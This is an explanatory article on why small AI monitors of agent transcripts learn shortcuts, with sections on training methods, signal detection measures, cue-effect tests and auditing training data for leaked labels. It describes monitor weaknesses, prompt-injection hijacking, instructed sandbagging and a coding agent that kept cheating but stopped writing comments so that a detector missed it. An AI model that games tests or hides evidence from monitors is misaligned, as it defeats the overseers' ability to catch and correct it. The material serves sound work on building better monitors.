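# Separating model size from training data and reward design when explaining shortcuts in AI monitors

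## How a monitor is trained and where a shortcut can come from

A monitor is a model that reads an AI agent's transcript and decides whether to flag it for misconduct. The agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step it reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as a file search or an email client. The tool's output becomes part of the conversation before the next step. The transcript contains the task, the agent's actions, its tool calls and their outputs, and may also include the reasoning the agent wrote along the way.

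Developers often want a monitor to be a small model. Small monitors sometimes learn to react to surface features of a transcript instead of the misconduct in it. Their size may be the cause, but the training data or the training reward can produce the same behaviour in a model of any size.

The monitors evaluated in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the operator picks the score at which a transcript goes to review. Those in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) answer yes or no. For both kinds of monitor, the miss rate is the share of misconduct that the monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that it flags.

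### Why developers want small monitors

The reason is mostly cost. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Agent transcripts are long, and some monitors read them many times. One design that Pramod and colleagues tested rereads the whole conversation at every new message, so it reads 5,050 messages in total for a 100-message transcript.

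*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports how much computation and time a mid-sized monitor needs, using a 27-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Even under the most favourable assumptions, each check took 4 to 8 times the computation of the agent's own turn. For mixture-of-experts agents, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each word, it took 41 to 64 times as much. A check lasted 33 seconds, while the fastest agent finished its turn in under six.

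OpenAI limits the computation needed for monitoring by working in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of very lightweight classifiers that check the agent's internal activity. For most traffic, a model-based reviewer then reads only what those classifiers flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, though the figure depends heavily on the workload. Someone who monitors another company's agent usually has no access to the agent's internal activity and needs a model that works from the text and uses little computation.

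A cheap model may also be nearly as accurate as an expensive one. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared several models at labelling nine types of failure in the same 100 transcripts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels 94.9% of the time and cost $0.31, while GPT-5.4 agreed 96.4% of the time and cost $4.89. These were failures on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which are probably easier to spot than misconduct. Price is also a poor guide to size. DeepSeek-V3.2, a very large model, cost the least, at $0.17, and agreed with the human labels 96.2% of the time.

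### From labelled transcripts to a trained monitor

Monitors are trained on transcripts labelled as misconduct (positives) or benign (negatives). Most developers start with a general-purpose model and train it further on these examples in one or two stages.

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The model receives a transcript and a target answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make each successive word of the target more probable. The target often comes from a stronger model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, built a monitor this way from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. Their data generator supplied a label and risk category for each of about 3,000 examples, and GPT-5.4 wrote the matching answers. They discarded answers that contradicted the labels. Other developers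 take the labels from the stronger model too, so the small monitor also learns that model's mistakes.

Some developers use SFT without reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of four-billion-parameter model this way, on 153,581 labelled examples. Others use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), SFT was meant to teach the monitor the list of possible interventions and the answer format.

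The reinforcement-learning stage is often GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. The monitor now writes its own answers. For each transcript it samples a group of them, a program gives each answer a reward, and the training code converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

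Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods compared each answer's reward with an estimate from a critic, a second model typically as large as the one being trained. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

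Take one positive transcript and eight sampled verdicts, with a verdict-only reward: 1 if the final flag matches the label and 0 if it does not. Six of the answers flag the transcript and two call it benign. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about 0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about −1.73. (Some code divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation, which gives 0.54 and −1.62. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

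The formula in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of correct answers in the group. If only one of the eight verdicts had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the monitor learns nothing from that transcript in that round.

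The two stages can have opposite effects on how often a monitor flags. Zheng and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model judged 98.9% of negatives correctly but only 22.2% of positives, so it rarely flagged anything. In a separate comparison, their monitor after SFT got 91.1% of positives and 69.3% of negatives right, so it flagged too much. Ordinary GRPO then brought the two figures to 88.3% and 75.3%. Half of their reward depended on naming the right category of risk, so it was not based on the verdict alone.

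### An unusual tool name

Suppose a company's agents handle customer records, and misconduct means sending records to someone who isn't authorised to receive them. A developer collects 1,000 transcripts that show misconduct (positives) and 1,000 that don't (negatives). An unusual file-transfer tool called `sync_bridge` appears in 900 of the positives and 100 of the negatives, so a monitor trained on these transcripts could learn to treat the tool itself as a sign of misconduct. To guard against this problem in their own monitor, Zheng and colleagues added benign transcripts that used the same tools as the harmful ones.

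The name `sync_bridge` is a cue, a surface feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine whether the conduct is misconduct. The evidence is the part of the transcript that does, which here is the recipient's address and whatever the user or the company's rules said about who may have the records. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue and fails on transcripts where the cue does not match the label.

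One such rule is to flag every transcript that contains `sync_bridge`. It classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 training transcripts (90%) correctly without checking who received the records. If the company later makes `sync_bridge` its standard way of moving files, a monitor using this rule will routinely flag legitimate file transfers and still miss an agent that leaks records by ordinary email.

Whether a feature is a cue or evidence depends on the task. If company policy banned `sync_bridge` outright, a call to it would be evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes this point and distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Its example of the second kind is a set of bird photographs in which only the waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. The tool name's correlation with misbehavior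 could have either origin. Misbehaving agents might prefer `sync_bridge`, perhaps because it leaves fewer logs, or the engineer who generated the positives may have happened to use a simulated office in which that tool was installed.

### Rival explanations

If a small monitor trained on these transcripts relies on the tool name, one explanation is that it has too little capacity. Capacity is what a model can represent and compute, usually approximated by its number of parameters. To use the evidence, the monitor may have to connect an instruction near the start of the transcript with an address forty steps later, then apply a rule about who counts as authorised. Spotting a tool name takes far less capacity. If the monitor can't make that connection, the name is the best predictor it has left. Removing the name would then lead it to guess more rather than use the evidence.

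The data alone could be enough to produce a shortcut. Training pushes a model to match the labels, but the labels carry no information about how to arrive at them. According to the same survey, models tend to learn the easier of two features that both predict the label, and they also rely on a cue when the relevant features are noisier than the cue. A model with plenty of capacity could therefore rely on `sync_bridge`, especially if other details of the examples leak the label. Zheng and colleagues offer some indirect support. They kept the model and the number of training examples the same and added the benign transcripts with reused tools. On one benchmark, the monitor's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed misconduct with false alarms, rose from 69.2 to 75.2. That is a sizeable gain, although F1 does not measure how much the monitor had relied on tool names before.

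A shortcut may instead come from the reward. A verdict-only reward gives a correct flag the same score whether the monitor relied on the tool name or on the evidence. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes training one monitor by GRPO with two different rewards, and its results show that changing the reward can alter a monitor. With a right-or-wrong reward, the monitor caught slightly more attacks on some datasets, but performance on clean tasks was slightly lower than with a reward based on word overlap with a reference answer. The comparison did not examine shortcuts.

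Small and large models often differ even before monitor training, because they come from different families or generations with different pretraining data. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, before any monitor training, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.5% accuracy on whole transcripts, while the older seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 60.5%. Comparing models from different generations therefore doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

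Starting accuracy, meaning how often a model answers correctly before reinforcement learning begins, affects how much GRPO can learn from each kind of transcript. If a model gets a certain kind right one time in twenty, the chance that all eight samples in a group are wrong is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so about two-thirds of those groups produce no learning. If the model is right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups produce no learning. If the transcripts that a weak model sometimes gets right are mostly those with `sync_bridge` in them, most of the learning will come from those transcripts, which could strengthen the shortcut. The effect of starting accuracy is hard to separate from that of capacity because small models often start lower, and part of any effect of size may come from starting accuracy.

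It is also possible that larger models rely on cues more. In the example, the tool name points to the wrong label in 200 transcripts, 100 positives without the tool and 100 negatives with it. A small model that follows the tool name keeps getting these wrong, and the errors keep pushing it towards another rule. A large model could follow the tool name and memorise the 200 exceptions, reaching perfect accuracy on the training set without learning to check a recipient. The survey gives this as a reason why models with more parameters than the data require can be more prone to shortcuts. Larger models might also learn cues too faint for a small one, such as a recurring phrase pattern in the generated positives.

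The survey also describes a method that suggests the opposite. It uses a deliberately low-capacity network to find features that are easy to learn, and therefore likely to be cues, and then reduces their influence on a larger network. This assumes that the small network will rely on the easy features. Neither idea establishes how size affects shortcuts in language models that read agent transcripts, and even the direction of any effect is uncertain.

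The experimental question is therefore whether a smaller model relies more on the cue when data, reward and training are held fixed. Confounding occurs when another factor that affects the outcome also differs between the groups, so its effect can't be separated from that of the factor under study. If the small monitor learned from transcripts in which `sync_bridge` marks misconduct and the large one learned from a cleaner set, a difference in how much they rely on the name could come from size, data or both.

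## What a gap between a small and a large monitor shows

Published comparisons of small and large monitors usually give one score per model, and the models tend to differ in more than size. To tell whether size caused a gap, a reader needs to know everything else that differed. The reader also needs to know what kinds of mistakes went into the score, because a monitor can perform badly without relying on a cue.

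### Listing what differed

*AgentDoG* (2026) compares monitors on 500 agent transcripts, half of them safe and half unsafe. A transcript counts as unsafe if the agent behaves unsafely at any point, including by acting on malicious text planted in a tool's output. The project used SFT to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on synthetic transcripts, and this monitor classified 92.8% of the test transcripts correctly. Qwen3-235B, from the same family but with almost sixty times as many parameters, classified 84.6% correctly.

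It would be a mistake to conclude that small monitors are as good as large ones, because only the small model had been through monitor training. Arranging the scores by size and training makes this plain:

| Model | No monitor training | Trained on AgentDoG's data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | none listed |

Without monitor training, the large model led the small one by 23 points. Training then raised the small model's score by 31 points, to 93%. The effect of size among trained monitors is unknown because there is no score for a trained 235B model. If that model also scored 93%, training would have closed the gap. If it scored 99%, the small monitor would still make seven times as many errors. A crossed experiment, which trains every combination of size, data and reward, would provide the missing scores.

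The test may also have favoured the trained model, since the same kind of generator produced both the test and training transcripts. None of the 2,292 tools in *AgentDoG*'s test library appears in the training data, so memorising names like `sync_bridge` would not have helped a monitor. Other patterns from the generator could still appear in both sets. For each transcript, the generator writes a summary of how the attack succeeded or how the agent dealt with it. If the monitor reads that summary, the summary reveals the label, and a model trained on such transcripts has had more chance to learn to rely on it.

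Scores on other tests fit this suspicion but don't prove it. The trained small model beat the untrained large one by 8.2 points on AgentDoG's own test, but by only 6.7 and 2.8 points on two tests from other groups. *ATBench* (2026) reports results on a harder version of AgentDoG's test, with longer transcripts in which the harm can come well after its setup. The small model scored 64.0% on that version and the large one 59.2%, both more than 25 points lower than on the original. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) counts 503 safe and 497 unsafe transcripts in the harder version.

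Differences between model generations can persist after monitor training. AgentDoG's trained versions of the older Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B scored 87.4% and 87.6%, below the smaller but newer Qwen3-4B.

A model's "size" can mean the memory it needs or the computation it does per word. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion parameters on each word, so it is almost sixty times as large as the small model in memory but only five or six times as large in computation. *AdaGuard* (2026) has the same problem. It compares a four-billion-parameter monitor that uses all its parameters on every word with mixture-of-experts models that have 20 to 26 billion in total, and it warns that the comparison is not size-matched. The larger models take more memory and cost more to serve, but they don't necessarily do more computation per word.

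Monitors of equal size can also differ. *TRACE* (2026) tests two safety classifiers that different developers trained from Qwen3-8B, one on 1.19 million examples and the other on 2.80 million. A difference between them cannot come from parameter count, and anyone comparing either one with a larger model has to allow for a training effect of unknown size.

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied one training recipe to models of several sizes. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a plain prompt, a conversation and an agent transcript. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an objective that made its internal representations of the same case more similar across formats. Averaged over three tests, the model's F1 was 68.7 with this objective and 48.2 without it. Using the recipe on models with four and eight billion parameters brought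 consistent but small further gains. For these monitors, one choice in the training objective mattered much more than size.

That may not hold elsewhere. *BARRED* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to enforce different policies. Accuracy stopped rising at the smaller sizes on simple tasks, such as handling repetition in a dialogue, but kept rising with model size on privacy and health advice. Neither project measured how much its monitors relied on cues.

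### Failing to detect and flagging at the wrong rate

A monitor can make mistakes because it distinguishes poorly between misconduct and acceptable behavior. In the customer-records example, it might fail to connect the recipient's address with the rule about who may have the records, or it might treat the address as an ordinary part of the job.

Another monitor may tell the two apart well and still flag far too many or too few transcripts. A third may follow a cue such as the name `sync_bridge`. These failures all lower accuracy, but they need different remedies. A larger model might help with detection. A new threshold or prompt may be enough for a monitor that flags too rarely.

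Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates the ability to detect from the readiness to flag. It treats the monitor as if it gave each transcript a level of suspicion and flagged everything above a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the share of positives that the monitor flags and FA is the share of negatives that it flags:

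d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for positives and for negatives. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A monitor flags sparingly when c is positive and readily when it is negative. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both classes, which is only roughly true of real monitors.

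AgentDoG's results look different under these measures. The counts in the next table follow from its published precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of positives flagged), with 250 transcripts in each class. The d′ and c values include a common correction for rates near 0% or 100%, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | d′ | c |
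|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 61.6% | 132 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 63.0% | 70 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 84.6% | 174 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 92.8% | 239 | 25 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

The first two models have nearly the same accuracy, but the 32-billion-parameter model is much better at telling positives from negatives. Its accuracy is low because it hardly flags anything. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that having eight times as many parameters made almost no difference.

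In the last two rows, the trained small monitor beats the untrained large one by 8 points, yet their d′ is the same to one decimal place. The large model missed 76 positives and raised only one false alarm, so its threshold was far too strict for a test with equal numbers of each class. With a d′ of 3.0 and a neutral threshold, the formulas predict an accuracy of about 93%, so most of the small monitor's lead could come from its threshold. However, the large model's d′ is sensitive to the number of false alarms, and would have been 2.7 with three instead of one.

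Models of the same size can also fail in opposite directions. The untrained Llama3.1-8B flagged 248 of the 250 positives and every negative. LlamaGuard3-8B, a safety classifier built mainly for checking prompts and responses, flagged 17 positives and no negatives. Their accuracies were similar, at 49.6% and 53.3%, so accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error each model needs to correct.

Developers often report AUROC for monitors that give a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it lets them compare monitors without choosing a threshold. But the operator still has to pick one, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with identical AUROC can have very different criteria.

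The threshold also depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues ran each monitor with two prompts, one that asked only for a verdict and one that also asked for quoted evidence. Asking for evidence reduced GPT-4o-mini's miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 50%, so d′ did not improve. For Qwen3-14B, both rates fell, misses from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%. Whether one of these models looks better than the other could therefore depend on the prompt.

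*Represented but misread* (2026) found similar effects in a study of how language models make judgments. Changing the order of the answer options moved c, the measure of bias, by 0.78 on average and d′, the measure of sensitivity, by only 0.16. However, when the researchers deliberately changed the models' bias towards one answer, d′ shifted measurably in 28 of 72 comparisons. A tester can run small and large monitors under several prompts to see whether the gap remains, and reporting misses and false alarms separately takes no extra work.

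### What training on one kind of misconduct does

The study by Yang and colleagues shows how training can change a monitor's threshold and its detection in different ways. Their benchmark has 3,010 test items in 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving answer and a benign answer to the same task. A monitor that only recognises the task will give both answers the same verdict and get one wrong, so it cannot do better than chance. The 153,581 training examples were not required to be paired this way.

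The items cover three categories. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and code with security holes. In the sycophancy and bias category, a hint such as a user's stated opinion leads the model to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a test or instruction without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a flaw in an automatic checker. The researchers left specification gaming out of the training data to test whether a monitor could learn to recognise it from the other two categories.

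In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained only on insecure code. The procedure was later repeated with Qwen3-8B to test whether limited capacity explained the results.

| Monitor | Insecure code: misses | Insecure code: false alarms | Gaming in code: misses | Gaming in code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| 4B, after training | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
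| 8B, before training | 14.8% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| 8B, after training | 0.3% | 2.9% | 89.9% | 1.0% |

After training, both monitors were almost perfect on insecure code but missed far more specification gaming than before. Yang and colleagues describe this as negative transfer, meaning that training on one task damaged performance on another. The false alarms suggest a narrower reading. The four-billion-parameter monitor was already poor at telling specification gaming from honest code, with a d′ of 0.4, and training did not make it worse at that (d′ was 0.5 afterwards), but it flagged much less. The larger monitor's d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.1, although a false alarm rate of 1% makes the second figure imprecise.

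Training on sycophancy in question answering had the opposite effect on the four-billion-parameter monitor. It missed at most 21% of the misconduct in any test category, and only 5% in the category it had trained on. But it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign answers, depending on the category. In the training category, d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.2, so the monitor was flagging more answers but was no better at telling misconduct from benign answers. The miss rates alone would have made the training look very successful.

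The eight-billion-parameter monitor did better with the same training data. In the sycophancy category its false alarm rate was 18%, against 66% for the smaller monitor, and its d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.9. Size may explain the difference, but the two models also started from different training, since the small one was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release than the original Qwen3-8B. The experiments also used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

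After training on all the data, the smaller monitor missed 70% of specification gaming in code and the larger one missed 77.9%. Each missed more than it had before training. Doubling the parameters therefore did not make up for the missing category, though a much larger model might.

A monitor can perform poorly on a new kind of misconduct without having learned a shortcut. The monitor trained on insecure code may have learned to detect real evidence, such as user input that a program inserts into a web page without cleaning it. A program that games its tests may contain no such evidence, so the monitor labels it benign. In that case, the monitor detects too few kinds of misconduct, but it judges insecure code on the right evidence.

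Good results on new data don't rule out a shortcut either. If the same generator wrote the training set and the new test set, a telltale phrase could appear in both, and a monitor that relied on the phrase would seem to generalise well. The paired items help only in part, because two answers to the same task can still differ in length or tone, and a monitor could use either as a cue. To find out whether a monitor uses a particular cue, the tester has to change that cue while keeping the conduct the same.

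### Measuring reliance on a cue

The first step is to sort the test transcripts into groups by label and cue. The running example has four groups: positives with and without `sync_bridge`, and negatives with and without it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) grouped celebrity photographs the same way, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. A monitor that has learned the correlation between label and cue should do worst in the groups where the correlation fails, which are positives without `sync_bridge` and negatives with it.

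*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) measures worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the groups. Unlike average accuracy, worst-group error does not improve merely because the easy groups contain more examples.

The cue effect is the change in how often a monitor flags transcripts when a tester adds the cue and leaves the conduct as it was. Suppose a tester takes 100 positives and 100 negatives and prepares two versions of each. They are identical except that one version uses `sync_bridge` and the other uses a common file-transfer tool. Two invented monitors produce these error rates:

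| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with `sync_bridge` | 20% | 2% |
| Positives without it | 20% | 38% |
| Negatives with `sync_bridge` | 20% | 38% |
| Negatives without it | 20% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 38% |
| Cue effect | 0 points | +36 points |

Monitor B flags 98% of positives with the tool and 62% of the same positives without it. For negatives, the rates are 38% and 2%. The cue effect is 36 points in both cases. Monitor A flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives whichever tool they use.

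Both monitors have a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so over the whole test they have the same d′ and c, and no measure that ignores the cue distinguishes them. If the tester had kept the correlation from the training data, with the tool in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, monitor B, which uses the shortcut, would have scored 94.4% and monitor A still 80%. After the company made `sync_bridge` its standard tool, monitor B would flag 38% of legitimate transfers.

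Monitor B uses the evidence better than monitor A. Among transcripts that all contain the tool, or all lack it, B's d′ is about 2.4, compared with 1.7 for A. But B's threshold drops when the tool name appears and rises when it doesn't. A large monitor could resemble B and a small one A. The larger model would then be both more capable and more dependent on the cue, which a difference in accuracy would not reveal.

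Worst-group error should be read alongside the cue effect. A monitor that flags every transcript has a worst-group error of 100%, because it gets all the negatives wrong, but its cue effect is zero. The pattern of errors across groups usually makes the cause clear. Errors are concentrated in both groups of negatives when a monitor flags too much, and in the two groups where cue and label disagree when it follows a cue.

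A cue effect of zero can also mislead. Llama3.1-8B flagged all 250 negatives in AgentDoG's test, so adding a suspicious tool name could not have raised its false alarm rate. It therefore helps to report the cue effect separately for positives and negatives, alongside the flag rate without the cue. If the monitor gives a score, a change in the score may reveal an influence that the verdict doesn't.

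The edit also needs a check, because a monitor might react to any unfamiliar tool name rather than to `sync_bridge` in particular. Replacing the common tool with another unfamiliar name that never appeared in training shows how much of the effect comes from the learned cue.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made this type of measurement in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five general-purpose models with no monitor training for the task. Each model evaluated an assistant's recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to be cheap and have good food and service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review in the material always revealed the violation. The researchers kept the recommendations and reviews fixed and varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its choice. One version had no account, and others went through the requirements step by step.

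The models rejected 99.3% of faulty recommendations when no account accompanied them and 100% when the most detailed account did. This cue effect is close to zero, but the rejection rate had almost no room to rise. The effect appeared in the correct recommendations, where the most susceptible model's wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed, a cue effect of 38 points.

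Part of the cause was how the researchers presented the evidence. In one condition, the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the wrong rejections in that condition cited the missing name. Adding the names sharply reduced wrong rejections, but some models still rejected more correct work when the account was longer. None of the models had trained on labelled examples of this task, so such training could not have caused this. Someone who finds a cue effect in a trained monitor should therefore also measure it in the original model and attribute only the difference to monitor training.

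The effect appeared mostly in three models with openly available weights, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus hardly changed. Chen and colleagues present this as a difference in suggestibility between individual models rather than between small and large ones, because the models came from four developers with different training methods and Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

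## Checking the training data for leaked labels and telltale style

A tester can measure a cue's effect only if someone already suspects that cue. Auditing the training data can uncover others. The audit should come before any comparison of small and large monitors, because both can score well without using the evidence if something other than the conduct reveals the labels.

Label leakage occurs when a training or test example contains information that reveals its label and would be absent in real use. A file name like `attack_0412.json` leaks the label, and a consistent difference in writing style between positive and negative examples can leak it just as completely.

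*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) gives the most thorough worked example, an audit of a corpus often used to train fake-news detectors. The corpus has 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors trained on it routinely reach an F1 above 0.98 (out of 1), but the two classes come from different publishers, so a detector could do that well by recognising the publisher. The same checks work on agent transcripts, in the order below.

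### Compare how the two classes came about

The first step, which requires no model training, is to record which model produced the transcripts in each class, what instructions and tools it had, and the transcripts' length, formatting and metadata. Any difference between the classes could leak the label.

MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how such differences arise. METR found hardly any natural examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, so it instructed one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to sandbag. The full dataset covers 21 models. METR built MALT to test monitors, but a monitor trained on it might learn to recognise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing style rather than sandbagging.

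The instructions also left traces in the transcripts, because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was "supposed to" sabotage the task. METR had a second model rewrite these passages, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It ran the same edit over the benign transcripts, because editing only the positives could have created a new difference between the classes.

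Sometimes the label only records which model wrote the transcript. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that labelled each coding transcript by whether a cheating or an ordinary version of the model wrote it. A detector trained on such labels can learn to tell the two versions apart, even on transcripts where the cheating version did nothing wrong.

Using one model to write both classes removes that leak but may leave others. A single model wrote all 12,536 transcripts in *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of agents that sometimes obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. According to its documentation, the model's style therefore cannot separate the classes. But Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that each category of transcript had its own template. The string "2026"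 appeared in 74% of the benign training transcripts and under 5% of the hijacked ones.

### Remove duplicates before splitting

If the training and test sets contain copies of the same documents, a model can score well by memorising them. Verma counted 6,251 duplicates in the news corpus. With these left in, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

Near-duplicates are a bigger concern with agent transcripts, because several runs of the same task can look almost identical. Jiang and colleagues kept all attempts at the same programming problem on one side of the split. They also scored detectors by comparing positives and negatives from the same problem, so a detector gained nothing from recognising which problems invite cheating. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the AUROC of a general-purpose Qwen3-8B model with a monitoring prompt fell from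 0.79 when they pooled all the problems to 0.67 when they averaged the within-problem scores.

### Train classifiers that see only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given only part of each example, preferably a part that should not be enough to determine the label. The method comes from research on natural language inference, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. According to Verma, researchers found in 2018 that models given only the second sentence did far better than chance, because the annotators' wording revealed the labels.

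Each article in the news corpus has a subject field, which takes one of two values for genuine articles and one of six others for fake ones. A classifier that saw only this metadata field reached an F1 of 1.000. For transcripts, the equivalent fields are run identifiers, timestamps, lists of installed tools and total length. If a field predicts the label this well but would not do so in real use, it has to be removed from the monitor's input. Earlier results obtained with it are not evidence that the monitor can read transcripts.

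One test gives the classifier each transcript without the decisive action. In the customer-records example, the auditor cuts the call that sends the records. The auditor should also cut the corresponding transfer from the negatives, or the gap will mark the positives. If the classifier still does well, it is using something else. That may be legitimate evidence, such as an earlier plan to hide the transfer, so someone needs to read a sample of the transcripts it gets right.

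Abbasi and colleagues found a leak of this kind in *AgentDrift*. Tool outputs were shorter in hijacked transcripts, even at steps where nothing malicious happened, which suggests that the generator caused the difference. Output length was the strongest feature in one of their classifiers. When they added 1,200 characters to the output that carried the attack, the share of hijacked transcripts that another classifier caught fell from 77% to 3%.

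The usual word-count method, TF-IDF, counts the words in each document and scales up the counts of words that few documents contain. A linear classifier then learns one weight per word and adds up the weighted counts. It cannot connect an instruction with an action forty steps later, so a near-perfect score suggests that wording alone separates the classes.

Abbasi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.999 this way on *AgentDrift* and 0.996 on AgentDojo, another benchmark of hijacked agents. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised transcripts and in no benign ones. They also appeared in 94.7% of the transcripts where the attack had failed, so the classifier was mostly detecting attempted attacks, whether or not the agent had obeyed.

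A low score on a partial-input baseline rules out only the features that the baseline uses. *AgentDrift* cited as reassurance a simple classifier that caught only 55.4% of hijacked transcripts. *DriftNet* (2026) lists that classifier's six features, which include the number of steps and a count of suspicious keywords. Word counts, however, separated the same data almost perfectly.

A high score does not always mean a leak, either. Jiang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.953 from word counts on their coding transcripts, where an agent that rewrites a test leaves real evidence in the words of the file. But part of that score did not hold up when they used the word-count detector to penalise the coding agent during reinforcement learning. The agent kept cheating but largely stopped writing comments, and the detector's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

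Running the whole procedure once with the labels shuffled is also worthwhile. Verma did this and got an AUROC of 0.497, about what guessing would give. A clearly higher score would have pointed to a bug in the code.

### Delete the strongest words and train again

A linear classifier's weights show which words it relies on. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined one trained to detect malicious instructions in prompts and found high weights on words like "disregard", "guidelines" and "concealed". The classifier gave a request for help writing an attack-resistant prompt a 0.85 probability of being an attack. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that none of the 50 strongest words in a detector of harmful answers referred to harm, and 32% were markers of step-by-step instructions.

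The next step is to delete these words and retrain. With the subject field already excluded, Verma's word-count classifier had an F1 of 0.9935 on the news corpus. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones, but removing it and the duplicates only lowered F1 to 0.9814. Then deleting the 100 strongest words lowered it to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 lowered it to 0.926. The deleted words included "said", "video" and the days of the week, which reflect how a news agency or a website writes. The classifier also reached an F1 of 0.933 with just 543 training articles.

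If the score collapses after a few deletions, the leak is local and the developer can probably filter it out. A slow decline like this one means the leak is spread through the style of the whole text. Filtering words won't fix that, so the developer needs different data.

### Hold out whole sources

A random split puts every source's style in both the training and test sets, so the auditor also has to test the detector on sources left out of training.

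The news corpus has no publisher field, so Verma split it by subject label, training on some labels and testing on others. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Splitting the articles by date hardly affected the classifier's ability to rank fake articles above genuine ones, presumably because the publishers' styles had not changed. A classifier can therefore do well on a date split while still relying on the shortcut.

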